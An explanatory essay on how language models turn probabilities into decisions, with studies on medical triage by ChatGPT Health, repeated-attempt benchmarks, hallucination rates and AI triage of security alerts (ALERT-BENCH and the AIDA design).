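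Real answers are sometimes wrong. If a sleepy administrator would wrongly vouch for one theft in five, the chance of a theft that slips through is 0.05 × 0.2 = 1%. The average loss from this is 1, which reduces the value of the call from 5 to 4. The call is worth even less if it takes an hour while the copying continues.

### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that answers the public's health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They used 60 case descriptions written by clinicians, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether relatives played down the symptoms. The service had to choose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within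 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

The service told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (51.6%). Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement breaks these results down by condition and adds four textbook emergencies that the service never missed.

| | Missed |
|---|---:|
| Asthma attack, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
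| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis, torn aorta | 0 of 128 |

The service often identified the danger in its explanations. For the asthma patient, it described the raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reason for less urgency. For the diabetic patient, it named ketoacidosis but called it early or mild and advised against going straight to hospital. A model's explanation doesn't necessarily show what produced its answer, but these errors look more like the result of a high threshold for recommending emergency care than of ignorance about the diseases.

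According to Pulse Today, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service and that the company continuously updates the model.

### Separating the probability from the decision

A model can miss an emergency because it gave the emergency a low probability, or because it gave a high probability but required an even higher one before acting. More medical training would help with the first problem but might not help with the second. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two problems using the same cases. They tested six models at three reasoning settings each. One of the models was GPT-5-mini, which ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on.

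In one conversation, the model gave the probability that the patient needed emergency care now. In another, it answered yes or no to whether the patient should go to the emergency department, so the stated probability could not influence the decision. Neither prompt specified how bad each kind of error would be. Yamin and colleagues then looked for the probability threshold that best explained each model's decisions, given the probabilities it had stated. A model that starts to answer yes at around 20% behaves as if a missed emergency were (1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.2 = 4 times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

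The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the probabilities separated emergencies from other cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. With high reasoning, the four models in the main comparison scored between 0.95 and 0.99.

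A high AUROC does not guarantee good decisions, because it does not depend on the decision threshold. A model that gave every emergency a probability of 4% and every other case 2% would have an AUROC of 1, but at a threshold of 9.1% it would send nobody to hospital. The models' default trade-offs between missed emergencies and false alarms differed a great deal. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department. Other models, given no instruction about how to weigh the two errors, caught 94% to 100%, with false alarm rates from 12% to 28%. The inferred cost ratios also changed when the same model used a different reasoning setting. An organisation that installs one of these models without stating its priorities therefore adopts a trade-off it did not choose.

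### Stating the costs

If the threshold is the problem, telling the model how bad each mistake is should help. Yamin and colleagues added a sentence to the decision prompt that assigned a cost to each mistake, for example 10 for a missed emergency and 1 for an unnecessary visit, and asked the model to minimise the expected cost. They tried seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. When a missed emergency was weighted five or ten times as heavily as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

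Most models with reasoning on closely matched their thresholds to the stated severity of misses relative to false alarms, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed their thresholds when reasoning was off or minimal. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios. When told to treat a miss as 100 times worse than a false alarm, they acted as if it were considerably less than 100 times worse.

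Steering looked less dependable in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Four versions of older models made diagnoses in four kinds of case and could defer the decision. Stated costs usually moved the decisions in the right direction, but GPT-5's decisions moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning.

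Deferring in that study, like the phone call, carries a fixed loss, so it makes sense only when that loss is smaller than the expected loss from each diagnosis. In some settings the models deferred almost every time, as though deferring carried almost no loss. They became more decisive when the prompt included a probability, even one that the same model had produced earlier. Supplying a probability should change only what a model believes, but here it also changed the losses implied by the model's decisions.

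Asking a model what costs it uses is a poor substitute for observing its decisions. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's decisions agreed with its self-reported costs in only 24% of cases, worse than picking among the three options at random. The costs inferred from its decisions fitted 82%. These were bound to fit better because the researchers had chosen them to match those decisions, but that doesn't explain the low agreement with the self-reported costs.

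A hospital can avoid some of this by asking the model only for a probability and letting an ordinary program apply the threshold. The formula's 0.091 may still be the wrong threshold, because Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models in the triage study were poorly calibrated. If emergencies are twice as common as a model's low probabilities suggest, the threshold applied to those probabilities should be about 0.045. The researchers recommend choosing the threshold from a sample of cases that local clinicians have reviewed. That threshold works as long as the model still ranks patients well and its errors stay the same, so someone has to keep rechecking it.

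### What the threshold leaves unexplained

Nobody can rerun the original test, because the version of ChatGPT Health in the study is no longer available and OpenAI has not published the service's instructions or safeguards. GPT-5-mini is a stand-in whose decisions resembled the service's more than any other model's did, but the service may have contained instructions that made it less likely to send people to hospital.

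The evidence about emergencies is also thin. The 64 emergency variants come from four case descriptions and two conditions, so an AUROC of 0.99 mostly means that a model ranks one asthma attack and one case of ketoacidosis above a range of milder complaints. The main analysis also leaves out 384 responses to borderline cases, in which physicians weren't sure whether the patient needed the emergency department or a doctor within two days. When Yamin and colleagues counted the borderline cases as emergencies and added the textbook cases, AUROC fell to between 0.88 and 0.94. That is still good, and probably closer to what a triage service would achieve with real patients.

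A badly placed threshold doesn't explain the whole gap either. At the same false alarm rate, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed. The original results suggest that the service's decisions were also inconsistent. It sent patients to the emergency department in 35 of 160 responses where seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours would have been enough, yet it told the asthma patient to wait in 28 of 32. A single threshold could produce that pattern only if the service gave the less urgent patients a higher probability of being emergencies. Threshold placement also doesn't fully explain GPT-5-mini's improvement under stated costs. Lowering a threshold normally catches more emergencies but raises more false alarms. GPT-5-mini improved without extra false alarms, which means that the prompt also made its decisions more consistent with its probabilities.

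When nobody stated any costs, the decisions of every tested model, including GPT-5-mini, implied that a miss was worse than a false alarm. It is therefore odd to describe the service built on GPT-5-mini as putting hospital resources ahead of safety. Poor calibration could explain the discrepancy. A 20% threshold implies that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, but a model using that threshold still misses a real emergency if it gives the emergency a 15% probability. An inferred cost ratio therefore reflects errors in a model's probabilities as well as its priorities.

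The format of the answers also matters. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the original cases to six models, though not to ChatGPT Health. On the four emergency descriptions, the models missed the emergency 17% of the time with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the miss rate was 50%. It fell to 21% when they kept the patient's wording but required a single-letter answer.

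All of those free-text misses were scored as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but the answers were often more urgent. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. About 60% of all free-text answers made the advice depend on something the model didn't know. The original prompt had ruled this out by telling the service to choose an option even if it would normally ask questions.

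For a diabetic with a meter at home, that advice is like phoning the administrator. Taking a reading requires little effort and can change the decision, so an evaluation that rules it out excludes what may be the best action. Fraile Navarro and colleagues admit that their design can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the graders scored it. A physician who reviewed a sample also doubted that the asthma patient, who accounts for 28 of the 33 original misses, clearly needed the emergency department. The 52% figure is thus a poor estimate of how often such services miss emergencies in general. These problems don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, though, since most guidelines-based triage would still have that patient seen quickly, and the service also missed ketoacidosis in five responses despite having the laboratory results.

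### When only the payoffs change

The chance that a student will drop out doesn't depend on the price of tutoring. If a model raises its estimate because tutoring is cheap, the cost of acting has wrongly changed its belief. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six small models for this error, using 200 cases from 20 subjects such as loans, hospital readmissions and machine failures. They first asked the models for a probability based on the evidence alone. Then they presented the same evidence and a choice, varying the costs and describing them in eight ways, including as an insurance premium and as a bet.

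When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, adding payoffs shifted their probabilities by about 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability in the same answer. For example, a model that gives a 30% chance of dropping out should offer support if the threshold is 9.1%, but these models often didn't.

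In a second test, the researchers withheld one or both costs from half the cases. One case describes a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine courses. The complete version states that unnecessary support costs 100 and an unprevented dropout 1,000. The incomplete version replaces the first figure with a remark that the support takes about 45 minutes. Given the incomplete version, the model should give a probability, name the missing cost and decline to choose. A model that always reported having enough information would have been right in 50% of cases. Without reasoning, the untrained models were right in only 11% to 43% of cases.

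Declining is correct under the formula but may be too strict for this student. If the chance of dropping out is 90%, support is the better choice unless an unnecessary offer costs more than 9,000, and 45 minutes of an adviser's time can hardly cost that much. A common-sense estimate of the missing cost is enough to decide, much as the known findings were enough in some of ClinDet-Bench's incomplete records. A model trained to decline whenever a figure is missing could learn to request numbers that wouldn't change its choice.

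Yamin and colleagues fixed much of the inconsistency by fine-tuning the models on examples that paired each model's own earlier probability with the action that follows from it. This taught the models consistency but did not make their probabilities more accurate. After training to reason step by step, three of the larger models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar wording. Asking them to reason step by step, without training, had already reduced their errors to 5–8%.

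The models applied what they learned well to new subjects but less well to new kinds of payoff. Models trained to answer directly still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of cases when a whole type of description, such as bets and trades, was missing from their training. Learning to spot missing costs also interfered with making decisions. The best arrangement used two models, one to check whether both costs were present and another to make the decision if they were. For five of the six base models, this pair got 88% to 99% of cases right from start to finish.

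All six models have at most 12 billion parameters, and larger ones seem to be much more coherent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested models on deciding whether to screen for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each model answered 16 questions about every case, and the researchers checked whether a single inferred probability could predict its answers. It did so well for the most capable models. Weaker models required a higher probability before acting when the choice was worded as a bet, but GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models tested for this effect, used nearly the same threshold regardless of wording.

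Even a coherent model may start from a different probability each time. When Smolin and Wilder had two mid-range models reason about the same case several times, about half the variation in the models' stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning they happened to write first. For an alert close to the threshold, this variation could determine whether the server stays connected.

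## Consistency and confidence as signs of error

Suppose a model judges the 3 a.m. backup four times and calls it theft in three runs and routine in the fourth. The disagreement is a good reason to have an analyst look, though it doesn't show which verdict is right. Four matching verdicts seem more trustworthy, but how much more depends on whether the model tends to repeat the same errors across runs.

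Researchers score repeated attempts in two ways. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and pass^k is the chance that all k are right. If a model is right with probability a on each attempt, and its errors are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − a)^k

pass^k = a^k

At 97% accuracy per attempt, the chance that at least one of four independent attempts is correct (pass@4) is above 99.999%, but the chance that all four are correct (pass^4) is only 88.5%. A mathematician with a proof checker can rely on pass@k because the checker picks out the proof that works. A security operations center (SOC) has no such checker for its verdicts, so pass^k is closer to what it needs.

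### Sixteen right answers in a row

Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's November 2026 test of elementary tasks, uses both measures. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that require the same skill but change names, word order or the layout of a picture. In one prompt, the model must say how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models, without tools.

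Their main measure, family pass^4, is the probability that 16 attempts are all right, four on each of the family's four prompts. If a model answers prompt j correctly in c_j of its six attempts, then

family pass^4 = the product of C(c_j, 4) / C(6, 4) over the four prompts

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts out of n. This is a harsh measure. A model that gets 23 of a family's 24 attempts right scores 5/15 × 1 × 1 × 1, or 33%, for that family.

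The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. If errors were independent, 16 attempts at 97% accuracy would all succeed only 61% of the time. The models did better than this because their errors were concentrated on a few prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six attempts.

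Concentrated errors are good for the score but bad for anyone hoping to detect errors through disagreement. The published figures make it possible to work out what would happen if each model attempted 1,000 such prompts four times:

| | Accuracy, single attempt | All four right | Some right, some wrong | None right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 975 | 4 | 21 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 958 | 26 | 16 |
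| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 915 | 38 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 526 | 310 | 164 |

A reviewer who checked only the mixed results would find many errors by Flash-Lite and almost none by Astra. Astra is the most accurate model in the test, with about 22 errors per 1,000 single attempts, but nearly all of those errors are on prompts it never gets right. This check is therefore less likely to find Astra's errors than those of any other model tested.

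The check may work somewhat better than the table suggests, because four wrong answers can also differ from one another. If a model counts five mugs, then six, then five again, the changing count is a visible sign that the answer is unreliable. Near misses of this kind, off by one or wrong in a single element, made up 40% of the failures. Some of Fable's failures were also refusals, which are easy to tell apart from answers.

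The prompts are not a fair sample of everyday questions either. The researchers kept an original only if at least one of five earlier models failed it at least once in four attempts, and they chose the variants in a similar way. Most of the 18 models came out later, so the prompts weren't chosen to make them fail, but the selection still makes errors look more common than in ordinary use. It probably also makes errors look more repetitive, because a prompt that one of the five models always gets wrong was certain to pass the filter, while one it gets wrong in 1% of runs had only about a 4% chance of failing in that model's four attempts.

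The 85.8% figure also does not mean that the models are less reliable than people. Human raters working with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original prompts right, which is below the top models' accuracy on a single attempt, and the raters did not have to get 16 right in a row.

### Errors that repeat

If a model gets a case wrong with probability q, the chance that k attempts include both right and wrong answers is

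1 − q^k − (1 − q)^k

If each attempt independently has a probability q of being wrong, the chance that four attempts include both right and wrong answers is 88% when q is 0.5 and 34% when q is 0.9. Twenty attempts raise the second figure to 88%. But when q is 1, the chance is 0 for any number of attempts. Repetition varies only the random choices that a model makes as it writes. Every attempt relies on the same training, prompt and evidence, so an error caused by any of these will recur.

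All five of Astra's answers to the tax question about Anna's condo overlooked the deadline, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. In the February 2026 intrusion, a model that mistook winupdate.exe for a Windows updater because of its name could do so in every run, and a majority vote would only make the wrong verdict look more reliable.

Letting a model reason for longer removes some repeated errors. Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 score on mathematical and rule-following tasks rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort. On vision tasks it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. The small gain on vision matters because most wrong answers in the test were visual errors, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Longer reasoning may not correct these errors, since a model that has misread a picture can reason carefully from the wrong count.

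Another way to look for errors is to change the question. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family of four related prompts, it mostly had trouble with only one and got the other three right every time. Small changes evidently matter. But many of the variants also changed the correct answer, so this result doesn't show how many errors an analyst would find by only rewording a question about a real alert, where the facts are fixed.

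A second opinion from another company's model should help more, because that model was trained differently. Different models still share some weaknesses, though by no means all, so their errors are not independent. Kelly and colleagues describe a family of four spatial puzzle prompts in which 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. That prompt accounted for 78 failed attempts, and the other three combined for 11. In families that at least three models failed, the worst prompt accounted for 61% of failures on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt.

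### What confidence has to do

A model's stated confidence might help detect errors that repeating the question does not, because a model can give the same answer every time but with low stated confidence. Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy at every level, so that, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right.

Calibration is not enough to find errors. A model that is right 95% of the time and attaches 95% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check, because wrong answers would need to receive lower confidence than right ones. Conversely, most models in Yamin and colleagues' triage study were poorly calibrated but ranked patients well, so a hospital could still have used their ranking to choose which cases a nurse should see.

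Smolin and Wilder found that stated confidence also varies between runs. Averaging several runs should reduce this variation, and is a better use of repetition than looking for a unanimous verdict. But averaging can't correct a bias that all the runs share.

Models also express doubt in words, some far more often than others. In Humanity's First Exam, Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures that another model labelled, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. When a different model did the labelling, the figures were lower (26%, 10% and 6%) but in the same order.

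The hedging helps identify errors only if the same models hedge less often when they are right, which the researchers didn't measure. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the model hedges in 39 of those. If it also hedges in 5% of the 900 right answers, 46% of the 84 hedged answers are wrong, so a reviewer should read them. If it hedges in 39% of the right answers, only 10% of the hedged answers are wrong, the same share as among all answers.

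Sometimes the error is visible in the response itself. In 42 of 132 failures on simple text procedures, most of them by small models, the steps in the response led to the correct result, but the final answer was different. A reviewer or a simple program could catch this mismatch without knowing the answer in advance.

### Guessing at expert facts

Declining to answer is the simplest way to express low confidence. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests this with questions that only an expert would be expected to answer, in fields including law, health and software engineering. In one, the model must give the heating value of a type of coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partly correct and "I'm not certain" as not attempted. Models have no search engine and are told in the prompt to answer only if they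 are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the test, says on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, that the current version has 3,000 questions, each asked once.

The firm calls its measure of guessing the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

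Astra's 59% rate covers only the questions that it didn't answer correctly, so it isn't the share of all its answers that were wrong. A model that knew 99 facts out of 100 and guessed wrongly at the last one would have a rate of 100%.

The other published figures give a fuller picture. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the test's results page, also reports a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. From this and the accuracy or hallucination rate, one can work out the rest:

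| | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all right and wrong answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% |

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly (79% versus 65%). GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Fable in accuracy, so its accuracy is between those two figures. Its 59% hallucination rate therefore means that it answered roughly 12% to 20% of all questions wrongly.

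The last column would matter most to someone who receives a definite answer, and the Gemini models look best there. They achieve this partly by not answering. Argon gives no fully correct answer to about half the questions, but it seldom gives a wrong one. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score gives equal weight to the harm of a wrong answer and the benefit of a right one, and Fable leads with 67. Once a wrong answer does a little more than three times as much harm as a right one does good, both Gemini models come out ahead of Fable.

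A high hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model is unaware of its ignorance, either. Models are told that a wrong answer is worse than none, but not how much worse, and a model that answers whenever its confidence exceeds 50% will guess quite often. A model can also achieve a low rate by declining nearly every question that isn't easy for it. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the lowest rates, at 8%. Carbon's rate varied with reasoning effort, from 4% at medium to 11% at high. To distinguish a low threshold for answering from poor self-knowledge, we would need the model to state a probability for every answer, including those it withheld.

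The models have clearly improved at this. Only three models scored above zero when the test appeared in 2025, and the best scored 4.8. The revised version drops the questions that had become too easy, and Fable still scores 67. But recalling a figure is only a small part of expert judgement, and results are less encouraging on tasks that involve weighing evidence, such as emergency triage and script concordance questions.

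### Handing over the doubtful cases

An organisation can use a model's confidence scores without trusting the exact percentages, by sending the cases with the lowest scores to people. For example, a model might judge 1,000 cases and get 50 wrong, with people reviewing the 200 lowest-scoring cases.

| | Errors in the 200 | Errors in the other 800 | Error rate in the other 800 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
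| Confidence is informative | 40 | 10 | 1.25% |
| Confidence is uninformative | 10 | 40 | 5% |

Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and people review the 200 cases where its confidence is lowest. If low confidence is a good sign of error, those 200 could include 40 of the errors. If confidence is unrelated to error, the review catches no more errors than a random selection would, and the error rate in the remaining cases stays at about 5%. The remaining cases can be even less reliable if the model is most confident where it is wrong, as it might be on a familiar-looking question with one changed detail. If only 2 of the 50 errors were among the 200, the error rate in the rest would rise to 6%.

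This assumes that the reviewers make no mistakes. The SOC analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study classified 83% of their alerts correctly. Reviewers with that accuracy would get about 33 of the 200 cases wrong. If the model's confidence was informative, the total would fall only from 50 errors to 43. If it was uninformative, the total would rise to 73, because the reviewers would make more mistakes on those cases than the model had. Reviewers with more time than those analysts had may do better, but handing over a case helps only if the person is more likely than the model to get it right.

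People and models tend to do badly on different tasks. In Humanity's First Exam, the human raters did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. They found counting objects and reading text in pictures among the easiest tasks, but the models were weakest on these. Across 19 types of task, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. A reviewer is therefore most useful for the kinds of case that models often get wrong, which may not be the ones the reviewer finds hard.

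When one error is much worse than the other, the cases most worth reviewing are those near the action threshold, which are not always the ones the model is least confident about. If a missed theft is ten times as bad as a needless shutdown, the threshold is about 9%. A model that gives the backup an 8% chance of being theft is 92% confident that it is harmless, yet a small error in that estimate would change what the analyst should do. A case with a 50% chance is more uncertain but well above the threshold, so the server should come off the network unless somebody can resolve the doubt quickly.

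An organisation also has to check some of the confident verdicts to find out whether its model's confidence is informative, because the errors found in the 200 reviewed verdicts don't show how many remain among the 800 confident ones. A random sample of 200 from those 800 would contain 2.5 errors on average if the true error rate is 1.25%, and 10 if it is 5%.

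## Security alerts: how attacks are dismissed

In a security operations centre, most of the confident verdicts that nobody checks are dismissals. An analyst who wrongly escalates an alert about a routine 3 a.m. backup takes up some of a colleague's time, but the colleague will probably spot the mistake. If the analyst wrongly closes an alert about a real attack, it may never be reviewed.

### From log to verdict

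Laptops, servers and firewalls log what happens on them and send the logs to a SIEM (security information and event management system). The SIEM converts the logs to a common format and raises an alert when records match one of its rules. In alert triage, a first-line analyst opens the alert, searches the SIEM for related activity, and checks other sources such as the asset database, which lists each machine's purpose and owner. The analyst then either closes the alert or escalates it to a more experienced colleague.

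Analysts can seldom tell from an alert alone whether it signals an attack. In *99% False Positives*, a study by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, practitioners attributed most false alarms to benign triggers, which are alerts set off by activity that has a legitimate reason. Analysts need local knowledge to recognise that reason. Moosmann and colleagues, for example, rated an alert about a company's own vulnerability scanner as trivial for an analyst with the context, but as needing further analysis without it.

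Yang and colleagues found that the most persistent "attacker" in their data from the supercomputing centre, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test its blocking system. Other departments ran scanners without properly telling the SOC, and some services had permission to move large amounts of data around the network, which might otherwise look like theft. The researchers could not explain 24% of the alerts, even after going through the alert categories with two of the centre's analysts.

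A model without local knowledge can mistake normal activity for an attack and misread a real one. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) examined reports from an earlier system that passed unusual computer activity to a language model without describing what was normal on those machines. The model interpreted a routine package-backup script as "Fileless execution, privilege escalation, and persistence", all techniques that intruders use. A security team using such a model might have to handle an escalation every time the backup ran. In the same reports, the model assigned only 3 of 16 known signs of a real attack to the right stage.

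### Giving the model the evidence

Models may also make the opposite mistake and dismiss an attack because they haven't read the relevant logs. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) tested four small models on half an hour of logs from a web server under attack and half an hour from the same server at a quiet time. The researchers invented an alert that said only "Suspicious behaviour" and asked the models for a verdict, 100 times for each period. At first, the models received only the alert and an overview of network activity, such as the most frequent warnings and addresses, and none of them ever identified the attack.

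The researchers then split the work into steps. The model first chose up to four ready-made database queries, with the option to add one of its own, and picked keywords to look for in the text logs. It then summarised the results, and finally gave a verdict or asked for another round. The models now identified the attack in 81% to 100% of runs, 93% on average. In one run, the search found 286 failed logins for a single user from a single address.

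For most of the models, the published verdicts don't support the claim in Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* that a model without such structure "will guess". Without the queries, GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" every time and Claude 3 Haiku did so 99% of the time, which is sensible because the overview did not include the failed logins. Only Gemma 3 always called the server's activity harmless. The rise from 0% to 93% therefore mainly measures the effect of supplying the missing evidence.

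With the queries, GPT-5-mini called the attack malicious in every run and the quiet period uncertain in every run. It distinguished the two perfectly, but a SOC that sends uncertain cases to analysts would save no work on harmless alerts. The study also covers only two periods on one server, and repeating each 100 times doesn't show how the models would do on a third period.

### ALERT-BENCH

Newer models can do very well when someone else selects the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly. But real alerts don't arrive with the relevant records attached. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find those records itself.

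The researchers replayed four days of recorded logs through a working SIEM and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. The only model they tested was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, but they organised its work in five ways. For each alert, the model could look up related alerts, search for an account or address, count events and look for unusual patterns, and then had to escalate or dismiss the alert. Some of the counts below come from combining rates that the researchers report separately.

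| | Procedure | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | False alarms (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Direct-Prompt | A few searches, then a verdict | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its verdict and revises it | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
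| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

The simplest procedure missed the fewest attacks and raised the fewest false alarms. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and did worst on both counts. Voting across three investigations caught no more attacks than a single investigation, which would be expected if the same errors tend to recur.

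GPT-4.1 caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts under at least one of the five procedures, but only 32 under all five. Many of the misses were therefore due to how the model investigated, and Tsegai and colleagues examined the records of all 6,235 investigations to find out what went wrong.

### What went wrong in the investigations

The model wrongly treated empty searches as evidence that an alert was harmless. Under ReAct, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. But a search may have found nothing because the model searched the wrong hour or used the wrong name. Sometimes an empty result is even a reason for suspicion. If a search for earlier uses of the 3 a.m. backup's storage address finds nothing, the company has probably never sent a backup there before.

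This habit is easy to overlook because most alerts are harmless. Across the five procedures, the model dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 937 of those dismissals (82%) were correct. But 82% of all alerts in the sample were harmless, so dismissing alerts at random would have been right about as often.

The model's investigation found nothing in 211 of the 602 missed attacks. In the other 391, it found something and still dismissed the alert. The records don't establish that empty searches caused the dismissals, because an attack that leaves few traces is harder to search for and may also be harder to recognise.

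The model's reviews of its own verdicts also did more harm than good. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong. About 90% of the verdicts were right before the review, so changing the same number at random would be expected to correct about 9 for Self-Refine and 15 for Chain-of-Verification. The reviews did only slightly better than chance.

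In 74 of the 95 changes under Self-Refine, the model found no new records and only reinterpreted information it already had. Self-Refine's review added 57 false alarms and 6 missed attacks, while Chain-of-Verification's added 53 false alarms and 54 missed attacks, which a security operations center (SOC) would consider much worse.

The model also didn't investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. If missing an attack is much worse than raising a false alarm, the threshold for escalating should be low, and a dismissal should require stronger evidence. Under all five procedures, however, the model made about the same number of searches before either verdict. Under four of them, fewer searches returned results before a dismissal than before an escalation. With ReAct, the model averaged 0.92 successful searches before dismissing an alert and 1.24 before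 escalating one. Fewer successful searches can be reasonable for an obviously routine alert, but none of the procedures required the model to establish that the alert was routine.

### AIDA, the redesign

Tsegai and colleagues designed a procedure called AIDA to correct these faults. The same model plays three roles, and an ordinary program, the Executor, runs the searches. In its role as Strategist, the model decides what to look for. The Executor records whether each search found something, found nothing or failed, so that the model can't easily confuse a failed search with an empty one. After at most five searches, the Strategist must give a verdict and cite its evidence.

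The Adversary then looks for errors in that verdict. It is given the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat the Strategist's mistakes. The Judge either decides the case or names the missing evidence and sends the case back, for up to three rounds in total. The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert, and either evidence of an innocent explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert to dismiss it.

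In one case, an employee's mail account had seven successful logins from the same internal address within three minutes. The Strategist was 95% confident that this was an attack, because a person would not log in that often. The Adversary pointed out that no logins had failed or come from outside the company, and that a mail program reconnecting to the server would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

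On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 attack alerts (3.1%) and raised 12 false alarms. It averaged 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, so dismissing now took more work than escalating. Each alert cost about 11 cents and took 13 seconds.

### Where the improvement came from

The debate between the roles seems to explain only a small part of the improvement. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, all correctly, but every one of those verdicts was to escalate a harmless alert. The Judge therefore prevented false alarms but didn't catch any additional attacks.

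A smaller test on 300 alerts, 54 of them from the attack, supports the same conclusion. The Strategist alone and the full system each missed 4 attack alerts. The Strategist raised 5 false alarms, compared with 1 for the full system, but processed less than a fifth as much text.

The large drop in missed attacks probably comes from the Strategist's instructions. They say that missing an attack is much worse than escalating an alert needlessly, that finding no related events doesn't make an alert harmless, and that with scans (automated probing for weaknesses), the alert's own text may be the only sign of an attack. Tsegai and colleagues don't report how Direct-Prompt performs with the same instructions. It might catch many more attacks, just as GPT-5-mini caught more medical emergencies once its prompt stated how bad each mistake would be.

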